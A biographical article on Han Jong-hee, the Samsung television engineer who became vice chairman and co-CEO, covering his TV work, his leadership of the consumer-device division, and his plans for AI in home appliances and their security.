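# Han Jong-hee: from Samsung television engineer to vice chairman and co-CEO

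## How did Han Jong-hee rise from television engineer to head of Samsung's TV business?

Han Jong-hee (1962–2025) was a South Korean engineer and executive who spent his whole career at Samsung Electronics. He joined its television development team in 1988 and became head of its TV business in 2017. When he died of cardiac arrest on 25 March 2025, aged 63, he was vice chairman and co-chief executive, in charge of the company's phones, televisions and home appliances.

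In his last years, Han led the work of putting AI into most of those products. Samsung sells about half a billion devices a year, and under Han it built AI chips into refrigerators, washing machines and vacuum cleaners, according to *Samsung Electronics co-CEO dies of heart attack at 63* (Lee, 2025). Few executives had as much say over the AI in household goods. Han reached that position through television hardware, and his first products with machine learning were televisions.

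Samsung Electronics makes finished goods and components, above all memory chips. Its revenue in 2024 was 300.9 trillion won, about $221 billion. It is the flagship of the Samsung group, the largest of the family-controlled conglomerates that dominate South Korea's economy. Han did not belong to the controlling family, as The Jordan Times' *Samsung TV pioneer Han Jong-hee dead at 63* points out. That family, the Lees, is in its third generation of leadership under Lee Jae-yong, known in English as Jay Y. Lee. His authority has never depended much on formal office. When the board nominated him as a director in 2016, he had never held a board seat, but people already regarded him as the group's undisputed leader, according to Fortune (2016). He became executive chairman in October 2022, and at the end of 2024 he was again not on the board.

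Han was a salaried manager whose position depended on company appointments rather than ownership. Samsung's *2025 Annual General Meeting of Shareholders Reference Material* (2025) lists his holding as 25,000 common shares out of nearly six billion, or about 0.0004%. The controlling shareholders together held 20%, much of it through affiliates such as Samsung Life Insurance. The Korean press uses the word "salaryman" for people who reach the top this way. Reporting on Samsung's management reshuffle of December 2021, Kim, Kim and colleagues described a line of "salaryman chairmen" who had started as ordinary recruits. Those chairmen, Kwon Oh-hyun and Kim Ki-nam, were semiconductor engineers, whereas Han rose through the television business.

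### From recruit to head of development

Han attended Cheonan High School and earned a bachelor's degree from Inha University in 1988. Samsung's English profile of him lists his subject as electrical engineering, but The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics CEO Han Jong-hee dies of heart attack* lists it as electronic engineering, which matches the department's name. He joined Samsung in 1988, in the development team of what is now the Visual Display business, which develops and sells televisions and monitors.

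His next posts were, in order, head of the LCD TV lab, development group leader, product development team leader and development director, according to Asia Economy's *Salaryman Legend '37-Year Samsung Man' Vice Chairman Han Jong-hee Passes Away (Comprehensive)*. The dates of the earlier jobs are not on public record, but Samsung's stock-exchange filing *Appointment of New Chief Executive Officer* (2022) gives dates for the later ones. Han headed the product R&D team from 2011 to 2013, the R&D office from 2013 to 2015, and the whole R&D team of the Visual Display business from 2015 to 2017. He took more than two decades to reach the first of these dated posts and another six years to reach the top of the business.

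For most of that time Han worked under Kim Hyun-suk, who ran the Visual Display R&D team from 2009 to 2011 and the entire business from 2011 to 2017, according to Samsung's *Appointment of New Representative Directors* (2018). Kim's role matters in judging what Han deserves credit for, because obituaries tend to treat Han's 37-year career as a whole and credit him with the entire history of Samsung television.

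### The televisions he worked on

Television engineers design the circuits that decode the signal, clean up the picture and drive the panel, as well as the lighting, power supply and cabinet. Their work changed several times during Han's career as sets adopted new ways of making a picture. Asia Economy's obituary credits him with having "participated in or led" the development of nearly all Samsung's sets, from cathode-ray tubes through plasma, LCD and 3D models to QLED. It doesn't specify which he led, but his job titles narrow it down a good deal.

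In 1988 a television was built around a cathode-ray tube, an airless glass funnel with an electron gun at the narrow end. The gun fired beams of electrons at the screen while magnetic coils swept them across it line by line, many times a second. Phosphors on the inside of the glass glowed red, green or blue where the electrons landed. A bigger picture needed a deeper and much heavier tube, which limited the size of living-room sets. Han was a new recruit in these years, so he took part in this work but did not direct it.

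Plasma sets replaced the tube with a grid of tiny cells between two sheets of glass. Each cell holds a mixture of gases such as neon and xenon. A voltage across the cell turns the gas into a plasma that gives off ultraviolet light, which a phosphor coating converts into visible red, green or blue. Every cell makes its own light, so blacks look good, but the panels use a lot of power. Han's known posts don't tie him to plasma in particular.

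Han's first leadership role was in LCD. Liquid crystals don't emit light, so a lamp behind the panel shines white light through two polarising filters with a layer of liquid crystal between them. The voltage on each dot of the layer controls how much it twists the light, and therefore how much gets through the second filter. A red, green or blue filter over each dot adds the colour. Early LCD televisions used fluorescent tubes as the lamp. Televisions sold as "LED TVs" are LCD sets that use light-emitting diodes instead, which allows thinner sets that use less electricity. In better models, the diodes also let the set dim the light behind dark parts of the picture.

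Samsung promoted LED televisions heavily from 2009, and later described Han in its shareholder material as "central" to their unveiling. The company was praising its own sitting chief executive and gave no details. The claim is plausible because Han had run the LCD lab, but Kim Hyun-suk headed television R&D from that year, so Han was at most one of the senior people involved.

The case for crediting Han with QLED is stronger. A QLED set is also an LCD, with a blue backlight. A film of quantum dots, semiconductor crystals a few millionths of a millimetre across, absorbs part of the blue light and emits very pure red and green. The size of a crystal determines the colour it emits. Purer primary colours let the set show a wider range of colours, and because little light is wasted, the picture can be very bright. TechRadar's *Samsung’s 85-inch Q9S QLED TV uses AI to upscale content to 8K* gives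 2,000 nits as the promised peak brightness of the first QLED generation and traces the line back to Samsung's SUHD sets of 2015 and 2016. QLED came out in 2017. Han ran television R&D throughout those years, so this is the one display technology whose development he can fairly be said to have led.

On 2 November 2017, Samsung named him president and head of the Visual Display business. Samsung (2017) called him highly influential in creating innovative televisions and said it expected him to lead "a renewed leap forward". KoreaWho reports that colleagues nicknamed him the "Rhino President" for getting past obstacles by steady effort.

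### Machine learning and the 8K set

Samsung also credits Han with a major part in developing its own video processing, the chips and software that improve a picture before it reaches the panel. Machine learning entered Samsung's televisions most visibly through this processing. In January 2018, two months after Han's promotion, the company showed what it called the world's first 8K AI technology at an event before the CES trade fair in Las Vegas, according to International Business Times' *Samsung AI Technology Turns Videos Into 8K Picture Quality*. Given the timing, most of the development must have happened while Han was still head of R&D. Samsung (2018) unveiled the resulting product, the Q900R, on 30 August 2018. This 8K QLED set came in four sizes from 65 to 85 inches and was due to go on sale at the end of September.

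An 8K screen is 7,680 pixels wide and 4,320 high. In 2018 there was almost nothing to watch at that resolution, so the TV had to fill in the missing pixels. According to TV Technology's *The Secret Behind 8K Upscaling*, an old standard-definition broadcast has 345,600 pixels per frame, compared with about 2 million for high definition, about 8 million for 4K and more than 33 million for 8K. One pixel of high-definition video therefore has to cover 16 pixels on an 8K screen, and one pixel of an old broadcast has to cover 96.

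The simplest method is to copy each pixel into a block, which makes edges look like staircases. A better method, interpolation, fills each new pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. This smooths the jagged edges but blurs the whole image, because averaging can't add detail the original pixels lacked.

To build a machine-learning upscaler, engineers take sharp pictures, shrink them to make poor copies, and train a model to turn each copy back into its original. After enough pairs, the model learns what slanted edges, hair and the outlines of letters usually look like at high resolution. The manufacturer trains the model in advance on its computers, and the television's own processor only applies the result to each frame. The detail it adds is a guess, though it may be a very good one, because the algorithm has to fill in what TechRadar called "information that simply doesn't exist".

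RedShark News wrote in 2018 that the upscaling feature's real-world performance and detailed workings were largely unknown. The feature didn't apply to computer, game or analogue sources, and the set's game mode switched off most picture processing to avoid delay. Samsung kept developing the technique. According to Samsung's *How does Neo QLED 8K TV AI Upscaling works?* (2024), the 2022 version used 20 neural networks, each for a specific kind of upscaling.

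This modest AI performed one narrow task inside the set, and its mistakes produced only a slightly odd texture in the picture. Han still needed it commercially, because without decent upscaling, buyers of a very expensive 8K television in 2018 would effectively have been watching 4K.

### The argument with LG over OLED

Samsung's main domestic rival, LG Electronics, had bet on OLED screens. Each pixel in an OLED panel contains organic compounds that glow when current passes through them, so the panel needs no backlight and a black pixel is off, whereas an LCD always leaks some light. But QLED sets could go brighter, and the organic compounds in OLED wear out with use, which can leave a faint permanent image on the screen. Samsung had sold an OLED television in 2013 and then dropped the technology.

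The quarrel became a legal dispute under Han. In 2019 LG complained to South Korea's Fair Trade Commission that the name QLED misled buyers because the sets were LCDs with backlights. Samsung responded with a complaint about LG's advertising, and in 2020 both companies withdrew their complaints. LG was right on the narrow technical point, because a QLED pixel does not make its own light.

After years of selling QLED as the alternative to OLED, Samsung's TV business under Han returned to OLED with screens that also used quantum dots, and ended up selling both. In a QD-OLED screen, the organic layer emits blue light and quantum dots convert part of it to red and green, pixel by pixel. Kim and colleagues reported that Samsung Display, the group's panel maker, began full-scale production of these screens in 2021. The first Samsung sets with them went on sale in 2022. KoreaWho describes Han as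 trying to expand in a market that LG led. In 2024 Samsung sold 1.44 million OLED sets, 42% more than the year before, for 27.3% of the OLED market, according to Samsung (2025).

### Nineteen years in first place

Every obituary of Han mentions Samsung's run as the world's largest television maker, which had reached 19 consecutive years when he died. The run began in 2006, the year of the "Bordeaux" LCD set, when Samsung overtook Sony. Samsung publicises the figures, which come from the market research firm Omdia. They measure revenue, according to Samsung's announcement of the twentieth year (Samsung, 2026).

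Samsung's 28.3% market share in 2024 was its share of the money spent on televisions, not of the number sold. Ranking by revenue favours companies that sell expensive televisions, and Samsung had 49.6% of the market for sets above $2,500. Omdia also counts sets shipped, and by that measure the Chinese maker Hisense came second in 2024, with 29.14 million sets, or 14% of the world total (Hisense, 2025).

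Han headed the business for roughly six years of its nineteen-year run. The run had already lasted eleven years when he took over at the end of 2017, and Yong Seok-woo succeeded him in November 2023 (SamMobile, 2023). Sanjeev Rana, an analyst whom Lee quotes, credits Han's leadership for Samsung's strong position over two decades, which is too generous. In 2006 Han was one engineering manager among many. From 2011 his teams developed the sets, for which he deserves substantial credit, but Kim Hyun-suk made the decisions about price, range and marketing.

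Samsung's share of world television revenue slipped while Han was in charge, from 31.9% in 2020 (Samsung, 2021) to 30.1% in 2023 (Samsung, 2024). He still defended the business well, keeping it in first place against cheaper and fast-improving Chinese competitors. He worried about them openly. Two weeks before he died, he told a reporter that "a company without technology should neither exist nor be created", according to Asia Economy's *Han Jonghee, Vice Chairman of Samsung Electronics, Passes Away*.

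On 7 December 2021 Samsung made Han vice chairman and put him in charge of all its finished products, while he continued to run the television business. Samsung (2021) attributed the choice to his expertise in television R&D and his part in the company's run at the top of the TV market, which had then lasted fifteen years.

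## What did he control as vice chairman and co-CEO?

Until December 2021 Samsung Electronics had three divisions, each under its own chief executive. Kim Ki-nam ran semiconductors and display panels. Kim Hyun-suk, Han's former superior in televisions, ran consumer electronics, which also included home appliances and medical devices. Koh Dong-jin ran phones and network equipment. The reshuffle that made Han vice chairman replaced all three men. Samsung merged consumer electronics with phones and networks and put Han in charge of the combined division, which Samsung Electronics (2021) named the Device eXperience (DX) division on 12 December. Kyung Kye-hyun, an expert in chip design, took over the semiconductor division, Device Solutions (DS). Display panels became a separate unit.

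NDTV called this the company's biggest reshuffle since 2017 and noted that Han had no experience in mobile. Samsung Electronics' *2024 Business Report* lists 2022 sales of 115 trillion won for smartphones and 33 trillion won for televisions and monitors, so mobile was about three and a half times the size of the business he knew.

Samsung wanted the merger to make its products work together better. Until then, the people who designed its phones had reported to a different chief executive from those who designed its televisions and washing machines. Kim reports in *Vice Chairman Han Jong-hee* that Han's first message to staff asked them to act as "One Samsung" and break down the walls between business units. He also told them to be "rule breakers" about outdated working practices. A new organisation for customer experience and multi-device experience, known as CX-MDE, reported directly to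 him. It was meant to make each Samsung device more useful to people who owned several, and Han's later plans for AI in the home built on the same idea.

### When he became chief executive

Samsung called Han its CEO from the day of the announcement, 7 December 2021, and he used the title himself two weeks later in *Innovating for a New Era* (Han, 2021). But the board did not formally appoint him until 15 February 2022, as Samsung told the stock exchange that day. Many obituaries give a different date. The Korea Times and Asia Economy put his appointment in March 2022, when Kyung joined him and the two-CEO arrangement began. ABC News' *Han Jong-Hee, who elevated Samsung's television business, dies* dates both titles to 2022, a year late for the vice chairmanship.

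The delays came from Korean company law. A formal chief executive is a "representative director", a board member with the legal power to act for the company. Han had been a director since March 2020, so the board could appoint him at any time, but Kyung had to wait until shareholders elected him a director at the annual meeting on 16 March.

The same rule left Han as the only chief executive for most of his last year. Kyung resigned as CEO and director on 21 May 2024, and Samsung Electronics (2024) named Jun Young-hyun, a veteran of its memory business, as the new head of DS. Jun was a vice chairman, like Han, but had no seat on the board. In November 2024 Samsung announced that he would also become CEO, and he took office on 19 March 2025, after that year's shareholders' meeting elected him a director.

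| Dates | Formal chief executives |
|---|---|
| 15 February to 16 March 2022 | Han |
| 16 March 2022 to 21 May 2024 | Han and Kyung |
| 21 May 2024 to 19 March 2025 | Han |
| 19 to 25 March 2025 | Han and Jun |

Company documents from the period between Kyung's and Jun's terms as co-CEO support this. Samsung Electronics' *Notice on Change of Chief Executive Officer* (2024) lists Han alone after Kyung's resignation. Han signed the opening message of Samsung Electronics' *A Journey Towards a Sustainable Future* (2024) as CEO, while Jun signed only as head of DS. Later that year, in Samsung Electronics' *2024 3Q Interim Report* (2024), Han and the finance chief, Park Hark-kyu, vouched for the accounts of the whole company, including its chip business. Most obituaries called Han "co-CEO", which was strictly correct only for about two years and then for the last six days of his life.

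### What he ran and what he shared

Han did not run semiconductors, even as sole chief executive. At the end of 2024 his stated responsibility on the board was still "overall management of the DX Division", and Jun had run the chip business since replacing Kyung in May. The Bloomberg obituary by Lee describes Han as in charge of everything at Samsung Electronics except semiconductors, which slightly overstates his role because Samsung Display and Harman, a maker of car electronics and audio equipment, were both outside DX.

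He did have one formal say in the rest of the company, as head of the board's Management Committee from April 2023. The committee, made up entirely of executive directors, could set business strategy, restructure operations and open or close foreign subsidiaries. It could also approve stakes in other companies worth between 0.1% and 2.5% of Samsung's equity, or roughly 400 billion to 10 trillion won at the end of 2024. It met twelve times in 2024, and more than half of the items it voted on concerned chips, including nine separate investments in the memory business. On the last day of the year it approved exercising an option to buy more shares in Rainbow Robotics, a robot maker, for 267 billion won.

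Han attended every meeting, and he and everyone else present voted for every proposal. He therefore shared formal responsibility for Samsung's spending on chips. It is unclear how much he influenced that spending, because unanimous votes don't show who shaped the plans beforehand.

Within DX, Han had the tightest control over televisions, which he kept running himself until November 2023, and home appliances, whose business unit he still headed when he died. At the end of 2024 he also took charge of a new Quality Innovation Committee, set up to raise quality across the company.

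The mobile business had its own head, Roh Tae-moon, also known as TM Roh, who had run it since 2020 after years in phone development. When he joined the board in March 2022, his stated responsibility was the mobile business. The analyst Sanjeev Rana told Lee that Han had an "overall supervisory role" in smartphones while Roh took the lead.

Their pay is consistent with that. Han earned 5.24 billion won in 2024, just under $4 million, and Roh, nominally his subordinate, earned 5.10 billion. Samsung Electronics justified the bonuses by crediting Roh with launching AI phones and Han with regional growth strategies and better connections between products. These explanations are brief and flattering, but they indicate who the company thought was responsible for what.

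Lee Jae-yong, the executive chairman, ranked above both men. He also had influence through Jung Hyun-ho, a close aide who headed the Business Support task force. Samsung made Jung a vice chairman in the same reshuffle as Han, and Kim and colleagues expected him to act as a de facto "control tower" for the group, drawing up its medium- and long-term strategy. He kept the post in the reshuffle of November 2024, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung Electronics Draws Semiconductor Sword*. So Han had a rival in planning who held the same rank and had closer ties to the controlling family.

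The board was also a check on him, at least formally. Samsung separated the roles of board chairman and chief executive in 2018 and has had outside directors chair the board since 2020, according to Asia Economy's *Jeon Young-hyun Appointed as CEO of Samsung Electronics*. At the end of 2024, six of the board's nine members came from outside the company.

In public, though, the division heads often spoke for Samsung. Han and Jun jointly issued the 2025 New Year message to staff, and Asia Economy noted that the vice chairmen had also issued the message in earlier years in place of Lee Jae-yong.

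### The results of his division

DX had higher sales than the chip division throughout Han's time in charge, although the chip division could make or lose far more money in a given year. The figures below are in trillions of won, from Samsung Electronics.

| Sales | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX | 182.49 | 169.99 | 174.89 |
| DS | 98.46 | 66.59 | 111.07 |

In 2023 the market for memory chips slumped, and DS made an operating loss of 14.88 trillion won. DX, Han's division, made an operating profit of 14.38 trillion. Samsung as a whole earned only 6.6 trillion that year, so it would have made a loss without DX. In 2024 memory prices rose by about 63% and DS made a profit of 15.1 trillion, according to Samsung Electronics' *Earnings Presentation*, while DX's profit fell to 12.4 trillion.

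Mobile and networks, Roh's side of the division, earned most of the DX profit, with 13.0 trillion won in 2023 and 10.6 trillion in 2024. Televisions and appliances, the businesses Han knew best, earned 1.2 trillion in 2023 and 1.7 trillion in 2024 on sales of about 56 trillion a year, a margin of 2 to 3%. Samsung blamed strong competition and slow demand for the weak television profits at the end of 2024. Samsung's share of the world smartphone market, by number of phones, also fell from 21.7% in 2022 to 18.3% in 2024.

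Han's record at DX was therefore steady. He kept a huge, mature business profitable through a bad stretch for the company, but sales in 2024 were still 4% lower than in 2022. The accounts also show little of "One Samsung". Three years after the merger, the company still presented DX's results to investors in the two old blocks, phones with networks and televisions with appliances, and said this was to avoid confusion.

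### Answering to shareholders

As chief executive, Han also had to face the annual shareholders' meeting. His first, on 16 March 2022, took place during a row over Samsung's phones. The Galaxy S22, the company's new flagship, had gone on sale the month before with a preinstalled program called the Game Optimizing Service. Running at full speed drains a phone's battery quickly and heats its processor, which has no fan to cool it. To limit both effects, the program reduced the phone's performance during demanding tasks, which can make a game less smooth.

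Customers complained that it was slowing down thousands of apps. Samsung denied this, saying it affected only games, according to The Elec. But a week before the meeting, the company released an update that let owners prioritize gaming performance.

Han bowed to some 1,600 shareholders attending in person and online and said, "We were unable to properly consider our consumer's needs." *Samsung CEO apologizes for stifling phone performance* (The Korea Herald, 2022), which quoted him, called it the first public apology over the affair by a top Samsung executive. *Samsung apologizes to consumers for Galaxy S22 performance* (Baek, 2022) reports that he apologised "for not understanding consumers' feelings".

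Although Han bowed, he apologised only for Samsung's misjudgment of what its customers wanted. He defended the program as a way of optimising the phone, and SamMobile's *Samsung CEO apologizes for Galaxy S22 throttling issue during annual shareholders meeting* (2022) reported that he also rejected the charge that it was a product of excessive cost-cutting. Han had been in charge of phones for three months, so he could have had little to do with the design of the S22. Roh had run the mobile business for two years, and shareholders elected him to the board at the same meeting.

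Samsung was one of the worst-performing technology stocks of 2024 because it had largely missed the boom in AI chips, according to Reuters' *Samsung to face questions from shareholders after AI chip failings*. Its Korean rival SK Hynix was ahead in the advanced memory that AI processors need, and Samsung had admitted in internal meetings that it had lost its technological edge.

Han presided over the shareholders' meeting on 19 March 2025. He said the surest way to raise the share price was to meet the market's expectations and become competitive in technology again, and promised that the company would do its best on both that year. He also warned that 2025 would be difficult and said Samsung would look for mergers and acquisitions to help it grow.

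The chip failings that angered shareholders had happened mainly in a division that Han did not run. But he could hardly disown them, because he had been the company's only chief executive for the previous ten months and had headed the committee that approved its chip investments.

### His death and his successors

Straight after the meeting, Han flew to China for AWE, the country's largest home-appliance fair, and for talks with business partners. He died on 25 March, the day before he was due to give the keynote speech at a launch of new Samsung appliances.

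Jun became sole chief executive from the date of Han's death, according to Samsung Electronics' *Notice on Change of Chief Executive Officer* (2025). Jun, a semiconductor specialist, now had formal authority over televisions and phones, much as Han, a television engineer, had had over chips. On 1 April Samsung made Roh acting head of DX. A spokesperson said the board was still considering whether to have two chief executives (Yang and Jin, *Samsung Elec appoints mobile chief as interim head of consumer and smartphone*).

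Samsung took nearly eight months to decide, naming Roh head of DX and co-CEO alongside Jun on 21 November 2025. The formal appointment followed a week later. Roh also kept the mobile business, so he had the direct control over phones that Han had lacked.

Both men kept their posts in the reshuffle of 20 November 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung opts for leadership stability in annual postings reshuffle amid record earnings* (2026). Samsung gave the mobile business to Choi Won-joon, so there was a separate phone chief under the head of DX, as there had been under Han.

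## What was his plan for AI in Samsung's devices, and which risks did he speak of?

From January 2024 Han presented AI as the way to make Samsung's phones, televisions and appliances work together, which had been the aim of the 2021 merger. Samsung would put AI into everything it sold to consumers and link the devices in each home so that they could share the information they collected about the household. Samsung's own security software would protect the links.

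### From "AI for All" to "Home AI"

Han launched the plan in Las Vegas on 8 January 2024, the eve of CES, under the slogan "AI for All". According to Samsung (2024), AI would make connected devices more useful while staying "in the background". Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Han Jong-hee* (2024) reports him saying that the company had invested in AI for more than ten years and would keep working to let anyone use it "easily and safely". His colleagues presented the products, including a refrigerator with an internal camera that recognises up to 33 kinds of food and suggests recipes for them.

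At a briefing the next day, Han said Samsung would put AI into every product it released from then on. He considered generative AI, which produces text, speech or pictures on request, especially valuable because it "becomes smarter the more it is used". A model improves this way only if the manufacturer retrains it on what users do or stores information about them for it to use, so his remark implied collecting a good deal of data. According to Asia Business Daily's *CES Press Conference Shows Commitment to AI Expansion* (2024), when reporters asked how home appliances would change over the next five years, Han replied that he would have made a prediction a year earlier, but generative AI was now changing things too fast.

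In *The Advent of the Bespoke AI Era*, a signed editorial of 1 April 2024, Han (2024) described his plans for Samsung's appliances. Samsung sells these under the name Bespoke, which it introduced in 2019 for products with customisable designs. Han called the 2024 range "the pinnacle of AI integration". He planned to add generative AI within the year so that people could talk to an appliance much as they would to a relative, and he promised more than 100 ways for Samsung's appliances to work together. On 3 April, he opened the launch of 15 AI products in Seoul.

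By September, five months after his comment about "the pinnacle", he was much more modest. At IFA, a large consumer electronics fair in Berlin, he told reporters that if consumers' expectations stood at 100, Samsung's product was "at around 30", according to Daum's *Samsung’s AI push has long way to go* (2024). He wanted to improve security first and the understanding of natural speech second. He thought these two improvements would meet 60 to 70% of expectations, as Asia Business Daily's *Paradigm Shift in User Experience with AI Home Appliances* (2024) reports. He gave no method for the score, so it's best read as a candid impression.

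In Berlin, Han also said that Samsung had first used AI to improve each device separately, and now wanted the devices to exchange data and adapt to each person. Chinese, American and German manufacturers were showing AI appliances by then. *Samsung CEO weighs in with AI connectivity to take on rivals* (Jie, 2024) quotes him as saying that manufacturers would compete over who could offer "a richer experience of connecting products".

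In January 2025, again at CES, he named this idea "Home AI". The system would learn a household's habits and adjust its devices to them, needing fewer and fewer instructions. "The ultimate goal when AI is integrated into products is automation," he said in The Korea Times' *Home AI to drive earnings recovery, Samsung Electronics CEO says* (2025). He wanted AI to take over whatever people found inconvenient, unpleasant or difficult.

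### How the devices were to work together

Samsung's SmartThings platform connects household devices. The owner registers each device in an app and can then control them together or set up routines. AI lets the system detect on its own what is happening in the home. A robot vacuum cleaner, for instance, measures distances with a laser and draws a floor plan, on which SmartThings shows where the other devices are. If somebody in the kitchen asks Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant, for music, every device in the room may pick up the request, but only the most suitable one responds. A recipe video can keep playing on the refrigerator while the speaker plays the song.

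The 2025 plan went further, with a feature called Ambient Sensing that would analyse people's movements and the sounds around them through devices in the home, according to Samsung (2025). In July 2024, Samsung had also bought Oxford Semantic Technologies, a British company specialising in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. If one link records that a family member is vegetarian and another that there are eggs in the refrigerator, software can combine the two and suggest an omelette.

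All this requires intimate information, such as when people sleep, what they eat and who is at home, so Han's plan depended heavily on where the AI ran and who could access the data.

With cloud AI, the device sends a request over the internet to a data centre, where a large model works out the answer. The model can be as big as the data centre allows, but the user needs a connection, has to wait for the reply and must let personal data leave the device. On-device AI runs on the phone, television or appliance itself. It responds quickly, works offline and can keep personal data on the device. Samsung's televisions already did their AI upscaling this way.

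The drawback of running AI on a device is that the models need a lot of memory. A language model with 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 6 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 16 bits. That is most of the memory of an 8-gigabyte phone. Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely, in 4 bits, which cuts the total to 1.5 gigabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Samsung's *Revolutionizing Everyday Devices Using On-Device AI* (2024) describes two other methods that its engineers use. Pruning removes the parts of a model that contribute least, and knowledge distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Even with these methods, a phone can't hold the largest models, and a washing machine has even less computing power.

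Samsung's Galaxy phones therefore use both kinds. Choi (2024) explained in *Human-centric, Hybrid AI Opens Up New Possibilities* that Live Translate, which interprets phone calls, runs entirely on the phone because calls are private. Other features use larger cloud models through partner companies and lack this privacy benefit.

Roh Tae-moon's mobile business, where Choi Won-joon headed research and development, did most of the work on Galaxy AI, Samsung's name for these phone features. They came out with the Galaxy S24 in January 2024. In Samsung's *Welcome to the Era of Mobile AI* (2024), Roh credited his engineers with the achievement and called developing the S24 the most rewarding period of his career. Samsung Research, the central laboratory of Han's division, developed Samsung's own generative models, named Gauss, and unveiled them in November 2023. Cheun Kyung-whoon, the division's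 chief technology officer, ran the laboratory. In the reorganisation of late 2024, Samsung also put him in charge of a new team to coordinate its AI business.

Han was responsible for both as head of the division, but his own contribution was the plan to connect everything. In an interview at CES 2025, he said AI took the largest share of Samsung's research spending outside semiconductors and that he would increase it significantly. Samsung was also investing in AI that ran outside its devices. It was buying graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD for several large data centres in Korea, according to The Star's *Samsung CEO touts AI fridges and washers after year to forget* (2025).

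### How Knox protects a home

Keeping data on a device does little to protect it if someone breaks into the device. Samsung addressed this risk with Knox, its family of security systems, and Han repeatedly cited two of them.

Knox Vault protects a device's most valuable secrets, such as PINs, passwords, fingerprint data and the keys that unlock encrypted files. It is in effect a small separate computer with its own processor, memory and storage. It releases protected data only if the user enters the right password, and it imposes a longer wait after each wrong guess, so an attacker can't simply try every combination. Sensors check for odd temperatures, voltages and laser light, which are signs of tampering with the chip, and the storage erases itself if it detects an attack. According to Samsung's *Knox Vault*, the secrets stay safe even if an attacker fully controls the main processor. But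 such an attacker could still do plenty of harm outside the vault, for example by reading messages on the screen.

Knox Matrix, announced in October 2022, covers all the devices in a household (Samsung, 2022). The devices monitor one another for threats through a private blockchain that the company calls Trust Chain. A blockchain is a record shared by several devices, which makes it hard for any one of them to falsify an entry unnoticed.

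A criminal could find a software flaw in a refrigerator with a camera, a touchscreen and Wi-Fi, then replace part of its system software, hoping to use it to reach the owner's phone.

1. At the next check, the refrigerator has to prove to the phone and the television that it is running genuine software. The usual technique is for a protected chip to calculate a digital fingerprint of the software and sign it.
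2. The phone and the television compare the fingerprint with the approved one. The criminal's changes have altered it, so the check fails.
3. The other devices stop trusting the refrigerator. They no longer share passwords or data with it, and they ignore its requests.
4. The owner sees the problem on a dashboard that lists the security status of every device. Once the owner has restored the genuine software, the refrigerator can pass the check and rejoin.

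Samsung has described the mutual monitoring, the isolation and the dashboard. SC Media's *Samsung announces blockchain based security for smart devices* pointed out that the company gave no technical details when it announced the system, so the fingerprint is an assumption based on how such checks normally work.

Such a check doesn't stop a thief who logs in with the owner's stolen password, because the software hasn't been changed. In Berlin, Han mentioned some protection against that. Owners could use QR codes to give visitors access to particular devices for a set time, and SmartThings would block anyone who tried to register the household's appliances to another account.

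Samsung has also argued that a home becomes more secure as its owner connects more devices, but this is doubtful. More devices can do more checking, but each one also adds software that may contain flaws, and Samsung warned in its announcement that one compromised device put all the others at risk. In a footnote, the company added that Knox Matrix could not guarantee complete protection.

The protection also arrived more slowly than Han's editorial suggested. In April 2024 he wrote, in the present tense, that Knox Matrix "monitors and protects" Samsung's connected appliances. Three months earlier, the company had said only that it would extend the system to televisions and Family Hub refrigerators, which have a large touchscreen, during the year. The plan of January 2025 included the extension to all appliances with Wi-Fi, according to Asia Business Daily's *Leading Leadership for the Next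 100 Years with Home AI Innovation* (2025). The protection also depends on security updates, which Samsung promises for seven years on appliances released since January 2024, although many people keep a refrigerator longer.

### What Han meant by safe AI

When Han spoke of safe AI, he nearly always meant AI that was secure from hackers and kept personal data private. He gave his strongest warning in the April editorial, writing that even the best AI would be worthless and "could be dangerous" if it failed to protect users. He then discussed Knox and the security ratings of two appliances. Both had earned the highest rating for connected devices from UL Solutions, an American testing company, and he said no other home appliance had done so.

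The evidence he gave for public concern was weaker than it looked. He cited an Ipsos survey of 17,000 people in 17 countries, in which 42% called "better security" a very important application of AI. That figure measures how many people wanted to use AI to improve security, not how many worried that AI products were insecure.

He also wanted AI to be easy for everyone to use. The Korean version of the editorial mentions older consumers in particular, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Open the Era of 'Bespoke AI'* (2024). The washer-dryer had voice control and a 7-inch touchscreen that older people could read and use easily. A refrigerator door opened at a light touch. At the launch that week, Han promised to serve consumers "of all ages and environments" safely and comfortably. Later plans included having Bixby recognise the voice of a family member with poor eyesight and switch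 the screens to high contrast.

This list was sensible for a maker of household goods, but it left out the mistakes AI can make without an attacker. A voice assistant may misunderstand an instruction, and a home automation system may act on a wrong guess about what people want. Han treated poor speech recognition as a shortcoming that disappointed customers rather than a danger.

He came closest to the wider debate about AI's risks in his opening speech at the Samsung AI Forum on 4 November 2024. He said that "how to use AI more responsibly" was becoming more important as AI became more powerful, according to Asia Business Daily's *Discussing the Future of AI with Global AI Experts* (2024). At CES that January, he had accepted the "great social responsibility that comes with AI technology", as GamesBeat's *Samsung forges ahead with AI for all message* (2024) reports. He did not say on either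 occasion what irresponsible use would look like.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was far more specific at the same forum. He warned of AI-assisted hacking and of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and called for systems designed to prevent dangerous behaviour. He also wanted countries and companies to coordinate, according to Daum's *Global scholars discuss AI’s future at Samsung forum* (2024). Daum's *Samsung CEO highlights AI safety research* (2023) reports that Kyung Kye-hyun, then Han's co-CEO, called for more research on the safety and trustworthiness of AI in his own opening speech a year earlier. Kyung also gave little detail, but he treated safety as an unsolved research problem.

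Han is not known to have spoken publicly about losing control of AI, its catastrophic misuse or how governments should regulate it. He may have discussed them inside the company. In public he kept to the risks of the products he sold, even in November 2024, when he was Samsung's only formal chief executive and the company had already signed international promises on severe AI risks.

### How far the plan had got

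Han's best figure for adoption was the number of SmartThings users, which he put at 370 million in January 2025. He said it had grown by about 20% a year for three years, which implies about 214 million at the start of 2022. Samsung had an advantage over Amazon and Google because it could build the hub into a television or refrigerator that people were buying anyway, instead of having to persuade them to buy a smart speaker or another hub.

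But the figure counts users of the platform, who may well include people who only use the app to switch on an air conditioner. It doesn't measure how many people used the AI features or whether they found them helpful. Han's own score of 30 out of 100, four months earlier, suggests that many did not find them helpful.

Retailers were also slow to understand the idea. Han admitted to The Korea Times that when he presented it in 2024, they said it sounded fine but they didn't really know what it meant. He said they now understood the strategy and found it attractive, and he expected them to change their shop displays.

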